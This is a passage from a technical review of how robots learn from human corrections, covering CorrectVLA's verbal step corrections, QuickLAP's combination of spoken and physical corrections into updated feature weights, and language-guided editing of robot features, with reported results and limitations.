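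Their method, CorrectVLA, addresses only errors of distance and force. A person watches a failed run and writes something like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts the dimension (vertical), the direction (down), the size ("more") and the time window. It converts the size word into a fraction of the largest step the controller allows: 0.3 to 0.5 for "slightly", 0.5 to 0.8 for "more" and 0.8 to 1 for "much". During the time window, the robot adds a movement of that size and direction to the policy's own. The policy then finishes the task by itself.

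The ranges explicitly define what "a bit lower" means, although the researchers chose them based on a few simulation trials and say that they depend on the robot. The correction only has to bring the arm to a position from which the policy can succeed, so it must improve the arm's position but need not be optimal.

After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, its policy began to miss grasps. One corrective sentence for each failing set of ten trials raised successes from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 with a new object. Successes at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero. In simulation, the sentences recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Some of those recoveries may be luck, because there was no comparison with retrying without a correction. A language model given the same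 videos wrote corrections that recovered none of the failures. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the method works because of the person's sense of size and timing. The researchers, who knew the robot well, gave the corrections themselves.

Each correction covers one task, and the robot replays the sentence at the same moment in every run, which works if it makes the same mistake each time. When the researchers replayed a correction on all 50 runs of a microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failed runs but caused 8 of the 41 successful runs to fail. The method cannot correct the most common failures, which are about which object is meant, because no added movement can express "the other bowl". The robot also learns nothing from the correction, and a new task needs a new sentence.

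The person may also be mistaken. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) observes that earlier systems typically take a verbal correction as valid guidance. In its method, an agent acting in a world described in text treats a correction as a hypothesis until its observations confirm the correction, contradict it, or prompt the agent to check. This makes sense for a factual claim such as "the cup is in the drawer", but less sense for "lower", because the person is the authority on what they prefer. Many real corrections mix a factual claim with a preference, such as "lower, or you'll hit the shelf".

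### Speaking while pushing

If words leave out the amount and a push leaves the feature ambiguous, the obvious remedy is to use both. In *QuickLAP*, the method of Abi Nader and colleagues mentioned earlier, the language model that marks the relevant features also proposes a change δ_i to each weight and reports how confident it is. The update for feature i is

new θ̂_i = θ̂_i + [τ_i v_i / (τ_i + v_i)] ΔΦ_i + [v_i / (τ_i + v_i)] δ_i.

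Here v_i is the prior variance, roughly η for a relevant feature and close to zero for others. τ_i is the variance of the language model's proposal, which is small when the model is confident. ΔΦ_i is the change the push made to the feature.

This example uses the push that raised closeness to the table by 0.30 and lowered uprightness by 0.10. Both weights start at zero, and η is 1. The values for the language model in this table are invented.

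| The person says | Language model's interpretation | New weights on closeness, uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.30, −0.10 |
| "Lower" | Closeness only; proposes +0.8, confident (τ = 0.1) | 0.75, 0.00 |
| "Not like that" | Could be either; proposes no change, unsure (τ = 10) | 0.27, −0.09 |

Saying "lower" keeps the robot from learning to prefer a tilted cup, but with "not like that" it learns almost the same thing as it would from the push alone. The push contributes only 0.03 of the 0.75, though, so when the words are clear, the amount comes almost entirely from the language model.

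The researchers also tested the simpler method, in which the words select the features and the push sets the amounts. On a simulated arm, the error in the learned weights was 0.100 with this method, 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with the full method. In simulated driving past a traffic cone and a puddle, the errors were 0.303, 0.594 and 0.076 respectively, though the full method's error varied a lot with the wording. Selecting the right feature helped in driving but did almost nothing for the arm, where most of the improvement came from the language model's estimate of how much to change.

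The robot did just as well in simulation when it left the push out of the formula, as long as the language model could still read what the push had done. The simulated person always spoke in terms that matched the robot's features. The result was similar when twelve expert users corrected a robot arm in the same scenario.

Less experienced people spoke less precisely. In a driving study, the 15 non-expert participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't name a feature. The combined method had a lower error than words alone (p = 0.015) or steering corrections alone (p = 0.040). Participants preferred it to both, though they didn't find it significantly easier to use. When one person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, the combined update avoided learning the wrong preference. This small study is the main evidence for keeping physical corrections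 alongside spoken ones.

The formula also interprets the two inputs differently. It treats the push as an improvement, through the change in feature counts. It treats the language model's proposal as a noisy estimate of the whole remaining gap between the robot's weights and the person's, which is closer to treating the correction as an optimal demonstration. If "a bit lower" is only a first step, the robot will underestimate how far the person wants to go. It doesn't become overconfident as the Kalman filter did, because it returns to the same prior variance before each correction.

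To help it work out what the speaker is referring to, the language model receives a description of the scene and of what the push changed. When a participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", the model identified the right object because the scene contained a cone and no coin. When someone says a vague "stay away!" beside a cone and a puddle, the model can mark both as relevant and propose a smaller change. The correction applies permanently, since the weights carry over to every later cone.

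Spoken corrections are also slow. Recording, transcribing and interpreting one utterance took roughly three to six seconds in these studies, whereas a whole run in the ten-person study of pushes lasted 15 seconds. The arm may have moved by the time the robot has interpreted "not there". The researchers expect smaller language models and faster transcription to cut the delay to under a second.

*QuickLAP* can only choose among features the robot already has. If the person says "you're too close to me" and the robot doesn't measure distance from people, neither the words nor the push can teach it the right weight. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model can use such sentences to add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific (from one laptop to all electronics, say) or hide one that doesn't matter. Describing a missing feature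 is much more direct than giving ten feature traces. The person still has to demonstrate by hand how much weight each feature should get.
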